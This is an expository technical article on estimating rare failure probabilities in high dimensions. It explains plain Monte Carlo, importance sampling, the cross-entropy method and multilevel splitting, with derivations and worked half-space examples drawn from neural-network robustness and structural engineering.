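# Splitting versus importance sampling for estimating rare failures in high dimensions

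## What is being estimated, and why does plain sampling fail?

Rare-event estimation is a branch of computational statistics for finding the probability of very infrequent events. Engineers use it to work out how often a bridge or a tall building would fail in an earthquake. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used it to find how often random noise in the input makes a neural network produce a wrong output. In both fields, a computer can run the system on random inputs and count the failures, but failures are so rare that this takes more runs than most people can do. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting are two families of methods that reduce the number of runs. Both go back to work by the physicist Herman Kahn and others around 1950. Engineers mostly know multilevel splitting as subset simulation, the form that Siu-Kui Au and James Beck gave it in 2001.

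### The failure probability

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, gave a definition for neural networks that fits other systems just as well. It needs the system, a probability distribution over its inputs, and a score function s, which turns the system's output into a number that says how near an input is to failure. Failure means a score of zero or more. The failure probability is then the chance that a random input X fails:

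p = P(s(X) ≥ 0)

Equivalently, p is the integral of the input density over the failure region, the set of all failing inputs. It depends on the specified input distribution, so the same network has one p under faint noise and another under heavy noise. Formal verification instead checks whether any failing input exists, and a verified network has p = 0. Webb and colleagues argue that a network which classifies objects in the path of a car will almost certainly have some failing inputs, so a manufacturer needs to know how common they are.

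*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives a small example in which a neural network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. The network has two layers of 20 neurons and labels about 95% of test images correctly. Independent Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, is added to each of the 784 pixels of one image that the network labels correctly. The failure probability is the chance that the noisy image gets a different label, and the dimension d, the number of random inputs, is 784.

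*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses a score that suits this case, the margin, which is the largest output among the wrong classes minus the output for the right class. The margin is negative while the label is correct and reaches zero when a wrong class ties with the right one. Here p describes a single image. Tit and colleagues point out that over a whole test set, a few fragile images dominate the average and make it large enough to estimate by plain sampling. For a single robust image, p can be extremely small.

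Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, describe the general set-up for structures. The load, such as the ground motion of an earthquake, enters as a sequence of random numbers, one or more for each time step. A finite-element model, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves the equations of motion for them, computes the response over time. The structure fails if the response, such as the displacement of the roof, passes a threshold at any moment, so the score is the peak response minus the threshold. If exceeding any one of several limits counts as failure, Beck and Zuev divide each response by its limit and take the largest ratio. The dimension grows quickly, since a 20-second record with a step of 0.02 seconds already has 1,000 inputs. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, says that a dimension of about 1,000 is not unusual in this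 field and that engineers have studied failure probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹.

Some systems have no obvious score. For vehicles and aircraft that must avoid collisions, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reports that the score is usually based on the miss distance, which is how close the two parties come to each other. Subtracting this distance from a safety limit gives a score that is positive when they come closer than the limit. A score is harder to define for language models. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no natural measure of how close a conversation is to a jailbreak, a user-provoked violation of the model's safety rules, and constructs a score from the internal activity of a second model that judges safety. Plain sampling uses only the sign of the score. Splitting and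 the cross-entropy method, which is the usual way to tune importance sampling, also use its size, so a poor score can make them perform worse.

### Gaussian inputs

Most of these methods assume that the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Zuev explains that this assumption loses little generality, because a simulation with dependent physical quantities generates them from independent random numbers anyway. The user therefore treats those numbers as the inputs and the conversion as part of the system.

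For Gaussian pixel noise the conversion is x₀ + σz, where x₀ is the clean image and z is the vector of standard Gaussians. For noise that is uniform between −ε and ε on each pixel, it is x₀ + ε(2Φ(z) − 1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, which turns a Gaussian number into one spread evenly between 0 and 1. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, also consider noise spread evenly through a ball of radius ε. To generate it, they draw two more Gaussians than the image's 784 pixels, divide the vector by its length, keep the first 784 coordinates and multiply them by ε. That problem therefore has d = 786.

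Simulated earthquake loads often start as white noise, a series of independent Gaussians. A digital filter gives the series a realistic mix of frequencies, and an envelope makes it grow and then fade. For general dependent inputs, engineers use the Rosenblatt transformation, which converts the variables one at a time, each conditioned on the ones before it, or the Nataf transformation, which needs only each variable's distribution and the correlations between variables. These conversions don't change p, but they can change the shape of the failure region. For example, a boundary that is flat in pixel space may be curved in Gaussian space.

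### The error of plain Monte Carlo

Ordinary numerical integration is infeasible at these dimensions because a grid with only two intervals per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Plain Monte Carlo avoids the grid by drawing n independent inputs from the true distribution, running the system on each, and reporting the share that fail. This requires n calls, where a call is one evaluation of the system.

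The error follows in a few lines. Let I be 1 if an input fails and 0 if it does not. Its mean is p, so the reported share is right on average. Since I² = I, the variance of I is p − p² = p(1 − p), and the average of n independent copies has variance p(1 − p)/n. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the coefficient of variation, the usual measure of relative error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

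When p is small, the relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 observed failures, and an error of 1% takes 10,000. If p = 10⁻⁶, then 100 failures take 100/10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ calls. A failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many calls for the same error. Wang and colleagues quote 10⁷ calls for p = 10⁻⁵, and Beh, Morio and Simatos (2026), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, quote 10⁹ for p = 10⁻⁷.

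Whether 10⁸ calls is too many depends on the system. They would take 28 hours with a small network that runs in a millisecond, but 190 years with a finite-element model that takes a minute per run.

If plain sampling stops early, its estimate is usually too low, even though the average over many runs is correct. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 calls, about 99 runs in 100 contain no failure and return zero. Nearly all the others contain one failure and return 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high. Tit and colleagues describe the same tendency to underestimate in rare-event estimation generally and attribute it to a long tail of large values, so the faster methods may underestimate too.

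The formula for the error does not contain d. Each input, whatever its dimension, contributes a single 0 or 1 to the average, and the spread of a 0-or-1 variable depends only on p. For the same reason, the shape of the failure region has no effect. Beck and Zuev remark that even a fractal-like region would leave the accuracy unchanged. This is why people still use plain Monte Carlo to check other methods when they can run enough samples.

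Beh and colleagues add that plain Monte Carlo becomes less efficient in high dimension in a way that this measure does not capture. The relative error at a given p and n cannot depend on dimension, because the formula is exact. But extra inputs may make each call require more computation, and learning the shape of the failure region, rather than just its probability, takes more failing samples when there are more directions.

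So plain sampling needs too many calls because failures are rare, whatever the dimension. Dimension starts to matter when a method steers its samples toward failure to save calls, because how well the steering works depends on the geometry of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

### The thin shell and the half-space example

The standard Gaussian density is highest at the origin, but in high dimension almost no samples land near it. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is x₁² + … + x_d². Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The distance is therefore close to √d, and its standard deviation is about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.71, however large d becomes.

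The paradox arises because volume grows with distance from the origin. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on numerical integration, gives the density of the radius r as proportional to r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2). The factor r^(d−1) comes from the surface area of a sphere and rises steeply when d is large, while e^(−r²/2) falls with distance. Their product peaks at √(d − 1). At d = 10 the peak is at 3, and the standard deviation is 24% of that. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image the peak is at about 28 and the standard deviation is only 2.5% of that, so about 95% of noise vectors lie in a thin shell, with lengths between 26.6 and 29.4.

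One simple failure region makes the consequences easy to calculate. Let u be a fixed vector of length 1, and let the system fail when

u·x ≥ b, with b = 4.753

The score is u·x − b, and the failure region is a half-space, everything on the far side of a flat boundary. The product u·x is a sum of independent Gaussians with mean 0, and the variance of the sum is u₁² + … + u_d² = 1, so u·x is a standard Gaussian. Hence p = 1 − Φ(4.753) = 10⁻⁶ for every d. Half-spaces are a common test case because the right answer is known. Zuev uses them at d = 2 and d = 1,000, and Tit and colleagues use them at p = 10⁻⁶ and p = 10⁻¹².

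The most probable failure point, the failing input with the highest density, is b·u, at distance 4.753 from the origin. With d = 784, it lies deep inside the shell, in a region that random samples never reach in practice. Failing inputs average 4.96 along u, just past the boundary, and are ordinary noise in the other 783 directions. Their typical distance from the origin is about 28.4, compared with 28.0 for inputs in general, and they lie about 28 from the most probable failure point.

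The same geometry explains why image classifiers tolerate a lot of random noise but not a small, deliberately chosen change. In the example, a change of length 4.753 along u causes failure, while random noise of length 28 causes it once in a million draws. The ratio of the two lengths is b/√d, about 0.17. Tit and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work by Franceschi and others that found a ratio of the same order, 1/√d, for neural networks.

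The half-space also shows how the number of inputs differs from the intrinsic dimension. The system has d = 784 inputs, but failure depends on only one direction, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. A system that fails when the length of x exceeds some limit has intrinsic dimension 784, since every direction counts. Beh and colleagues define intrinsic dimension using a subspace such that the projection of x onto it determines whether x fails. They make the common assumption that this subspace stays small as d grows, on the grounds that high-dimensional failure regions of practical interest often have this structure.

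A real classifier may be harder to handle than this example. For the digit network with 20 neurons per layer, *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* reports a huge number of dominating points, which are locally most probable failure points whose half-spaces together cover the failure region. These points need not lie in many different directions, but one half-space is clearly a poor description of that network's failure region. A method that fails on the easier example is therefore unlikely to do better on a real network, while success on it is much weaker evidence that the method will work on one.

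### Two ways to save calls

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal, a distribution shifted toward failure, so that failing inputs are sampled often. It weights each failure by the input's true density divided by its density under the proposal, which corrects for the shift.

Multilevel splitting writes p as a product of larger conditional probabilities, each the chance of passing the next level of the score after passing the previous ones. For instance, 10⁻⁶ can be written as six factors of one tenth. The method starts with a population of samples. At each level, it discards the samples that fall short, copies the others, and moves the copies with a random step called the kernel.

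Anyone choosing between splitting and importance sampling will first want to know how many calls each needs for a given p and a given error. Calls are a fairer unit than hours, which depend on the hardware, but the count has to include all the computation. Tit and colleagues, for example, count two calls for each network gradient their method computes.

We also need to know how the error changes as d grows while p stays fixed, and whether d or the intrinsic dimension is responsible. Webb and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method for neural networks because it relies on importance sampling, which they described as well known to scale poorly. That is true only of some versions of importance sampling and some failure regions.

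The methods also differ in what the user needs to know. It may be helpful or essential to know where the failure region lies, whether it has several separate parts, or whether the score rises steadily toward it.

The last group of results comes from tests on real systems, where it is hard to find a trustworthy value to compare estimates with. Plain Monte Carlo can provide one only if p is large enough to estimate with a feasible number of samples. Wang and colleagues could check their MNIST estimates this way, but their reference values for language-model jailbreaks came from limited samples and were uncertain by about 28%.

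## How do importance sampling and the cross-entropy method work?

To derive the importance sampling estimate, let f be the true density of the inputs and g the density of the proposal. As before, I(x) is 1 for a failing input and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by g inside the integral for p changes nothing:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) · (f(x)/g(x)) · g(x) dx

The ratio w(x) = f(x)/g(x) is the weight of an input. The second integral is the average of I(x)w(x) over inputs that come from g, so n independent draws from g give the estimate

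p̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

Each term has expected value p, so the estimate is unbiased for any n. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) state the only condition in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, which is that g must be positive wherever a failing input has positive density. If g is zero on part of the failure region, no draw can land there and the estimate averages less than p. Gaussian proposals always meet the condition because a Gaussian density is never zero, but in practice a region where g is tiny gets no draws either.

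In the half-space example, the system fails when u·x ≥ 4.753 and p = 10⁻⁶. Take as proposal a standard Gaussian with its center moved from the origin to m·u. The ratio of the two densities simplifies to

w(x) = exp(−m·t + m²/2), where t = u·x

The density factors for the other 783 directions cancel, because f and g agree there. With m = 4.95, about 58% of draws fail. A draw on the boundary has weight 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and a draw at t = 6 has weight 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. The average weight over all draws, counting those that do not fail as zero, is 10⁻⁶.

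### The variance and the ideal proposal

The draws are independent, so the variance of the estimate is the variance of one term divided by n:

Var(p̂) = (1/n) · (E_g[I(x) w(x)²] − p²)

One of the two factors of w turns the average over g back into an average over f. Let W be the average weight of failing inputs drawn from the true distribution. The squared coefficient of variation is then (W/p − 1)/n. In plain Monte Carlo, w = 1 everywhere, so this reduces to the earlier formula, (1 − p)/(np). For the half-space with m = 4.95, W/p is about 6.4. A relative error of 10% therefore requires (6.4 − 1)/0.1², or about 540 draws, compared with 10⁸ for plain sampling.

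The variance is zero if every failing input has weight exactly p. The proposal that achieves this is

g*(x) = I(x) f(x) / p

The density g* is the true distribution restricted to the failure region and rescaled. De Boer and colleagues point out that a single draw from it would give p exactly. But its formula contains p, the number the user is trying to find, and its shape depends on where the failures are. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020) instead treats g* as a guideline for choosing a g that resembles it and has a density that can be computed.

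A proposal can produce many failures and still give a poor estimate. Suppose we move its center to 10u. Almost every draw now fails, but nearly all of them are far beyond the boundary, at inputs that are very rare under f, so their weights are around e⁻⁵⁰. Most of p comes from inputs near the boundary, which are more than five standard deviations from the new center. A typical run of 1,000 draws misses them and gives an estimate of about 10⁻¹¹, five orders of magnitude too low.

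### How many draws a proposal needs

The usual measure of how far a proposal is from the ideal is the relative entropy from target to proposal, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = average of log(g*(x)/g(x)) over failing inputs x

The failing inputs again follow the true distribution. D is zero if g equals g* and grows as g assigns less probability to regions where failures are common.

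Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of draws needed is roughly e^D. If n = e^(D+t), the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4), plus a term that is small when the logarithm of the weight rarely exceeds its mean by more than t/2. If n = e^(D−t), and the logarithm rarely falls far below its mean, the estimate is almost always well below p, as it is in plain sampling with too few draws.

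The rule is easy to check for plain Monte Carlo, where g*/g equals 1/p at every failing input, so D = log(1/p) and e^D = 1/p. Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2023), in *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting*, give a slightly more general case, where the proposal is the true distribution restricted to a set containing the failure region. If that set has probability Z, then e^D = Z/p, as expected, since on average one draw in Z/p fails.

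For the half-space with the center at 4.95u, D is 1.57 and e^D is about 5. Moving the center to 10u raises D to 14.3 and e^D to 1.7 million, which is worse than plain sampling. If p instead falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² and the center moves out from 4.95u to match, e^D rises only to 7.

The rule gives the number of draws at which estimates begin to be usable, but precise estimates can take many more. In the half-space example it gives 5 draws, while a 10% error takes 540. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that their error bounds may not be tight, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that the main term of the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), against n^(−1/2) for an ordinary average. The rule also leaves a gap around e^D, as wide as the typical scatter of the log weights. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed this gap with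 an exact condition. The relative error tends to zero exactly when the weight of a failing input drawn from the true distribution, divided by p, becomes negligible compared with n. This means that no single typical failure may contribute a noticeable part of the total.

Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the variance, though it seems the more natural measure, often greatly overestimates how many draws are needed, because a few extremely large weights can dominate it even though they almost never occur. In one of their examples, each draw is 100 tosses of a fair coin, used to imitate 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 draws by relative entropy and 2.8 million by variance.

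A variance estimated from the draws can mislead in the opposite direction. In the run centered at 10u, all the observed weights are tiny, so their spread is too, and the wrong answer looks precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this flaw is general. For any tolerance, there is a fixed sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below it, however bad the proposal is. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over repeated runs, and accepting n only if this average is below, say, 0.01. The proposal at 10u fails this test because one draw usually accounts for most of the total. But the test cannot detect a separate failure region that no draw reaches.

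### Fitting a Gaussian by weighted averages

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, picks the proposal g with the smallest D from a chosen family. D is the average of log g* minus the average of log g, both over failing inputs. Only the second average depends on g, so minimizing D means minimizing the negative of that average, which is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name.

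For a Gaussian with center μ and the identity as its covariance matrix, −log g(x) is |x − μ|²/2 plus a constant. So the best μ minimizes the average squared distance to the failing inputs, and the point that does this is their mean. If the variance v in some direction is free as well, the part of the cross-entropy that involves it is

½ log v + S/(2v)

where S is the average squared deviation of the failing inputs from their mean in that direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = S. The same argument in all directions at once gives the full covariance matrix. The closest Gaussian to g* is therefore the one with the same mean and covariance as the failing inputs.

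The user does not know that mean, but can estimate it by importance sampling with whatever proposal is at hand:

μ̂ = Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

The covariance is the same weighted average of products of deviations from the mean. De Boer and colleagues show that the formula for the mean holds for every natural exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian and exponential distributions. They also considered minimizing the variance of p̂ directly, but this generally needs a complicated numerical optimization. They prefer minimizing relative entropy largely because the solution is a formula.

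### The steps of the cross-entropy method

At first, none of the draws will fail, so the weighted average is useless. The cross-entropy method therefore starts by fitting the proposal to easier events, defined by lower thresholds on the score, and raises the threshold as the proposal improves.

1. Draw N inputs from the current proposal, which at the start is the true distribution, and run the system on each.
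2. Rank the inputs by score and set the threshold so that a fixed top share passes it. If this threshold is above zero, use zero, the score at which failure begins.
3. Give each input that passes the weight f(x)/g(x), where g is the proposal it came from.
4. Compute the weighted mean and covariance of these inputs. They define the next proposal.
5. If the threshold was below zero, go back to step 1.
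6. Otherwise, draw a fresh sample from the last proposal and compute p̂ from it.

Beh and colleagues say the top share is usually 5–10%, while De Boer and colleagues allow 1–10%. A smaller share raises the threshold faster but leaves fewer inputs for the fit. Beh and colleagues describe a version that uses one batch of draws to set the threshold and a second, independent batch to fit the proposal, which takes extra calls.

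This example applies the steps to the half-space, with a top share of 10% and only the mean fitted. The figures are exact averages, as if N were unlimited. Positions are distances along u, so failure begins at 4.753.

| Round | Center of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Threshold | Weighted mean above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001% | 1.282 | 1.755 |
| 2 | 1.755 | 0.14% | 3.037 | 3.317 |
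| 3 | 3.317 | 7.5% | 4.598 | 4.799 |
| 4 | 4.799 | 52% | 4.753 | 4.948 |

In the first round, a tenth of standard Gaussian draws exceed 1.282, and those draws average 1.755. The second round draws from a Gaussian centered at 1.755, so its threshold is 1.755 + 1.282 = 3.037. The unweighted average of the draws above this threshold is 3.51. The weights lower it to 3.317, the average of such inputs under the true distribution. In the fourth round, the top tenth would begin at 6.08, well above the failure threshold of 4.753, so the method uses 4.753 instead and takes the mean of all the failing draws as the final center.

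With 1,000 draws a round, this search takes 4,000 calls, and the final estimate takes about 540 more for a 10% error. The user doesn't have to supply the direction u, because the mean of the best inputs points that way. But with a finite N, the fitted mean also has random errors in the other 783 directions, which is one reason the method gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

De Boer and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to estimate the probability that the shortest path across a small network is longer than 2. The network has five links whose random lengths are exponentially distributed, and the method adjusts their five means. With 1,000 draws a round and a top share of 10%, the thresholds were 0.575, 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and 2. The mean of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.69, while that of the third rose only from 0.10 to 0.13, so the fit in effect identified which links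 matter. A final sample of 100,000 gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with an estimated error of 3%. Plain sampling gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ with the same error, but took 10⁸ calls, compared with 105,000 for the cross-entropy method. With only five inputs, though, this is a very easy test of the method.

### Fitting the variance as well

In the half-space, failing inputs have a variance of only 0.036 along u. Copying this variance as well as the mean reduces the proposal's D from 1.57 to 0.39. Beh, Flayac and colleagues proved that for half-spaces this D tends to ½ log(2π/e), about 0.42, as p goes to zero, so the number of draws needed for usable estimates stays about the same however rare the failure is. They do not know whether this is true of failure regions in general.

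The same proposal gives an estimate with infinite variance. Its density along u falls off much faster than the true density, so a draw far past the boundary gets a very large weight. For example, a draw at t = 6 has a weight of 0.017, about 17,000 times p. About one draw in 84 million lands that far out. By their condition, the estimate's variance is finite only if the fitted variance along u is more than ½, and for a half-space the fitted variance is already down to 0.36 when p = ½.

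A run of a few thousand draws will almost never contain such a point, so its estimate will usually be good. *Beyond exponential tilting* explains that the two measures disagree because relative entropy averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the rare large ones, and that the gap between the measures has no upper limit. Beh, Flayac and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may even converge faster than this proposal once n is much larger than 1/p, but few people who can make that many calls need importance sampling. The error bar is a more practical worry, because it is computed from an estimated variance and the true variance does not exist here. Fitting only the mean avoids this problem in the half-space, because no failing input can then have a larger weight than an input on the boundary.

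### A smooth threshold

The standard method throws away 90–95% of its calls in every round, since inputs below the threshold have no influence on the fit. The improved cross-entropy method, which Uribe and colleagues describe and build on, replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one. Each input counts in proportion to

Φ(s(x)/τ) · w(x)

where s(x) is the score, Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function and τ is a smoothing width. When τ is large, inputs well short of failure still count for something. As τ shrinks to zero, the first factor turns into I(x).

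Each round lowers τ until the coefficient of variation of these products reaches a preset target. Choosing τ takes no further calls, because the scores are already known. The method stops when I(x) divided by Φ(s(x)/τ) varies little enough across the sample, since the smooth version then approximates real failure well. The last round's draws also provide the estimate, so there is no separate final sample.

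In the first round of the half-space example, the smooth version with width τ = 2 counts a draw at t = 0 as 0.009, one at t = 2 as 0.08 and one at t = 3 as 0.19. It uses all the samples, but most of them count for very little. Across all draws, the counts have a coefficient of variation of about 1.4. By the usual formula for effective sample size, N/(1 + 1.4²), the fit is about as stable as one based on a third of the draws, compared with a tenth for the hard threshold. The smooth version therefore gets steadier fits from the same calls, but it may need more rounds because the center moves only to 1.11 instead of 1.755.

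### Mixtures for several failure regions

A single Gaussian is a poor match when failures lie in separate regions. Suppose the half-space system also fails on the opposite side, when u·x ≤ −4.753. The mean of the failing inputs is then the origin. If a method fits only the mean, the fitted mean stays there and the threshold stays where it was in the first round. Fitting the variance too gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4.95 along u and an e^D of about 19. Using two Gaussians of ordinary width, one centered on each region, reduces e^D to about 5.

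Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, use such mixtures and fit them with expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first step computes, for each input i and each component j, the probability γᵢⱼ that the input came from that component. The second updates every component by the same weighted averages as before, with each weight multiplied by γᵢⱼ:

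- share of component j = Σᵢ I(xᵢ)w(xᵢ)γᵢⱼ / Σᵢ I(xᵢ)w(xᵢ)
- mean of component j = Σᵢ I(xᵢ)w(xᵢ)γᵢⱼxᵢ / Σᵢ I(xᵢ)w(xᵢ)γᵢⱼ

The covariances follow the same pattern. The two steps repeat, without new calls, until the fit converges. Cao and Choe add that the fitted means often coincide with the "hot spots" where an engineering system is likely to fail.

Their case study was a wind-turbine simulator that uses over 8 million random numbers in each run. They left those numbers at their true distribution and applied the proposal only to the simulator's explicit inputs. The same input can then lead to a failure on one run but not on the next, so they ran the simulator several times at some inputs and used the share of failures in place of I(x). No proposal can then remove all the variance, but the search involves far fewer dimensions.

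To choose the number of components, Cao and Choe use a criterion that balances the fit against the number of parameters. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, start with 20 components and add a penalty to the fit that shrinks the shares of the weakest ones until the algorithm drops them. They also mix in a heavy-tailed component, whose density falls off slowly with distance, because they found that light-tailed proposals take many rounds to reach very small probabilities. Its share is large in the early rounds, while the method is still searching, and shrinks as the other components settle on the failures already found. However, pruning can only remove components, so the method still depends on early draws landing near every region that matters.

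## How do multilevel splitting and subset simulation work?

Multilevel splitting keeps a population of samples from the true distribution and narrows it, one level at a time, to inputs closer to failure. It does not require fitting a proposal distribution. Cérou and Guyader (2014) report in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that the first users of the method were Kahn and Harris, who studied particle transmission, and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth, who studied the shapes of polymer molecules. Later versions work on any system that has a score.

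### The product formula

Take a rising series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, with L_K = 0. An input that passes one level has also passed all the lower ones, so the definition of conditional probability gives

p = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) · P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) · … · P(s(X) ≥ 0 | s(X) ≥ L_{K−1})

This holds exactly for any choice of levels below zero. Wang and colleagues point out that the last level must be the true failure event. If the score only approximates failure, and the run stops when the approximation reaches zero, the product is the probability of a different event.

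Plain sampling can estimate the first factor. Each later factor is the share of inputs above one level that also pass the next, so estimating it requires samples from the true distribution restricted to inputs above the lower level. We could get these by drawing from the full distribution and keeping the inputs that pass the lower level, but if only one input in 10⁵ does, each sample would take 10⁵ calls on average.

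Splitting avoids this by reusing samples. Suppose we have samples from the true distribution restricted to scores above L₁. The ones that also exceed L₂ are samples from the true distribution restricted to scores above L₂. There are fewer of them, so the method copies them to restore the original number and then moves the copies apart.

### Why the levels are adaptive

In the oldest form of splitting, the user chooses the levels and the number of copies in advance. If every survivor gets ten copies and one sample in ten passes each level, the population stays about the same size. But if one in twenty passes, the population halves at every level, and if one in five passes, it doubles, so after six levels it is 64 times smaller or larger than planned. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes the usual remedy, fixed-effort splitting, which draws exactly N copies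 at random from the survivors.

The levels themselves are harder to choose. The variance is lowest when all the conditional probabilities are equal, but finding levels with equal probabilities requires knowing how the score is distributed, which is most of the original problem. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, therefore proposed setting the levels during the run. Au and Beck had already done the same for structures in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). The user picks a survival share p₀, and the algorithm sets each level at the matching quantile of the current scores:

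1. Draw N inputs from the true distribution and run the system on each.
2. Rank the inputs by score and set the level so that a share p₀ of them passes. If this level is above zero, use zero.
3. Record the fraction of inputs that pass.
4. If the level is zero, stop. The estimate of p is the product of all the recorded fractions.
5. Otherwise, discard the inputs that fall short and copy the survivors until there are N again.
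6. Move the copies with the kernel, which rejects any step to a score below the level. Go back to step 2.

The inputs that pass the last level are all failures, and they follow the ideal proposal g*. The density of g* contains the unknown p, but splitting doesn't require that density because it estimates p from the recorded fractions.

If p is exactly zero, the algorithm as written never stops, because the levels keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues had to deal with this because a neural network may have no failing inputs within the allowed noise. The running product can only fall, so they stop once it drops below a preset minimum and report zero.

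### How the kernel moves a copy

The kernel has to change a sample without changing the distribution of the population. For standard Gaussian inputs, Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, uses a simple move from x to

x′ = (x + σW) / √(1 + σ²)

where W is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and σ sets the size of the step. The system then runs on x′. If the score is at or above the current level, x′ replaces x. Otherwise the sample stays at x.

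Dividing by √(1 + σ²) keeps the variance at 1, so without the level test the move would turn one standard Gaussian sample into another. The move is also reversible, so steps from any region A to any region B are as common as steps from B to A. Blocking every step that crosses the level therefore removes equally many in each direction and leaves the distribution above the level unchanged. For inputs that are not Gaussian, the more general Metropolis–Hastings method proposes x′ = x + σW and accepts it with probability min(1, f(x′)/f(x)) before applying the same level test.

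The survivors already have the right distribution, so the moves only need to make the copies different from each other. Small steps usually pass the level test but leave the copies close together, while large steps mostly fail it. In the half-space example, the fifth level is at 4.26 along u, and its survivors are at 4.48 on average. A step from that average position passes with probability 53% when σ = 0.3, Walter's choice, but only 6% when σ = 1. Beck and Zuev suggest adjusting the step size until the kernel accepts 30% to 50% of its steps.

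Systems that evolve over time allow a different way of refreshing the copies. Suppose a structure's response first passes the level eight seconds into a simulated earthquake. Beck and Zuev describe a version that keeps the first eight seconds of the load and redraws the rest. The new run always passes the level, so the method rejects no copies, and only the part after eight seconds has to be simulated. However, every copy must share its parent's physical parameters, so this version cannot handle uncertainty about quantities such as stiffness.

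### The half-space example

The system again fails when u·x ≥ 4.753, so that p = 10⁻⁶. With one sample in ten surviving, the exact levels, as if N were unlimited, are these:

| Level | Position along u | Score | Share of all inputs that pass | Average position of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.282 | −3.471 | 10⁻¹ | 1.755 |
| 2 | 2.326 | −2.427 | 10⁻² | 2.665 |
| 3 | 3.090 | −1.663 | 10⁻³ | 3.367 |
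| 4 | 3.719 | −1.034 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.959 |
| 5 | 4.265 | −0.488 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.479 |
| 6 | 4.753 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.948 |

The first level is the same as in the cross-entropy method, but the later levels rise more slowly in splitting. The cross-entropy threshold was already 4.598 in the third round, because each new proposal is a full-width Gaussian centered near the last threshold, and many of its draws land far beyond that threshold. The splitting population keeps the shape of the true distribution, which thins out quickly above each level, so the gaps between levels shrink from 1.28 to 0.49.

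Each level reduces the probability by a factor of ten, whatever the system or the shape of its failure region, so the number of levels is about log p / log p₀, rounded up, where p is the failure probability and p₀ = 0.1 is the conditional probability at each level.

In a real run the levels vary a little. The sixth might come out at 4.74, just below the failure threshold of 4.753, and the run would then need a seventh level with a fraction close to 1. If the sixth comes out above 4.753, the algorithm uses 4.753 instead and records a fraction slightly over one tenth.

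### The error in the ideal case

Suppose first that the levels are fixed and that the N samples at every level are independent of each other and of all earlier levels. The fraction that passes level k is then a plain Monte Carlo estimate of the conditional probability P_k, and its squared coefficient of variation is

v_k = (1 − P_k)/(N P_k)

The average square of each fraction is P_k²(1 + v_k). For independent factors these averages multiply, so the squared coefficient of variation of the product is (1 + v₁)(1 + v₂)…(1 + v_K) − 1. When N is large the v's are small, and this is close to their sum. If all K conditional probabilities equal p₀, the result is

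squared coefficient of variation ≈ K(1 − p₀)/(p₀N)

For the half-space, K = 6 and p₀ = 0.1, so the squared relative error is 54/N, and an error of 10% requires N = 5,400 samples per level. The error is larger when the conditional probabilities are unequal. If one of the six were 0.01, another were 1 and the other four were 0.1, their product would still be 10⁻⁶, but the squared relative error would be 135/N.

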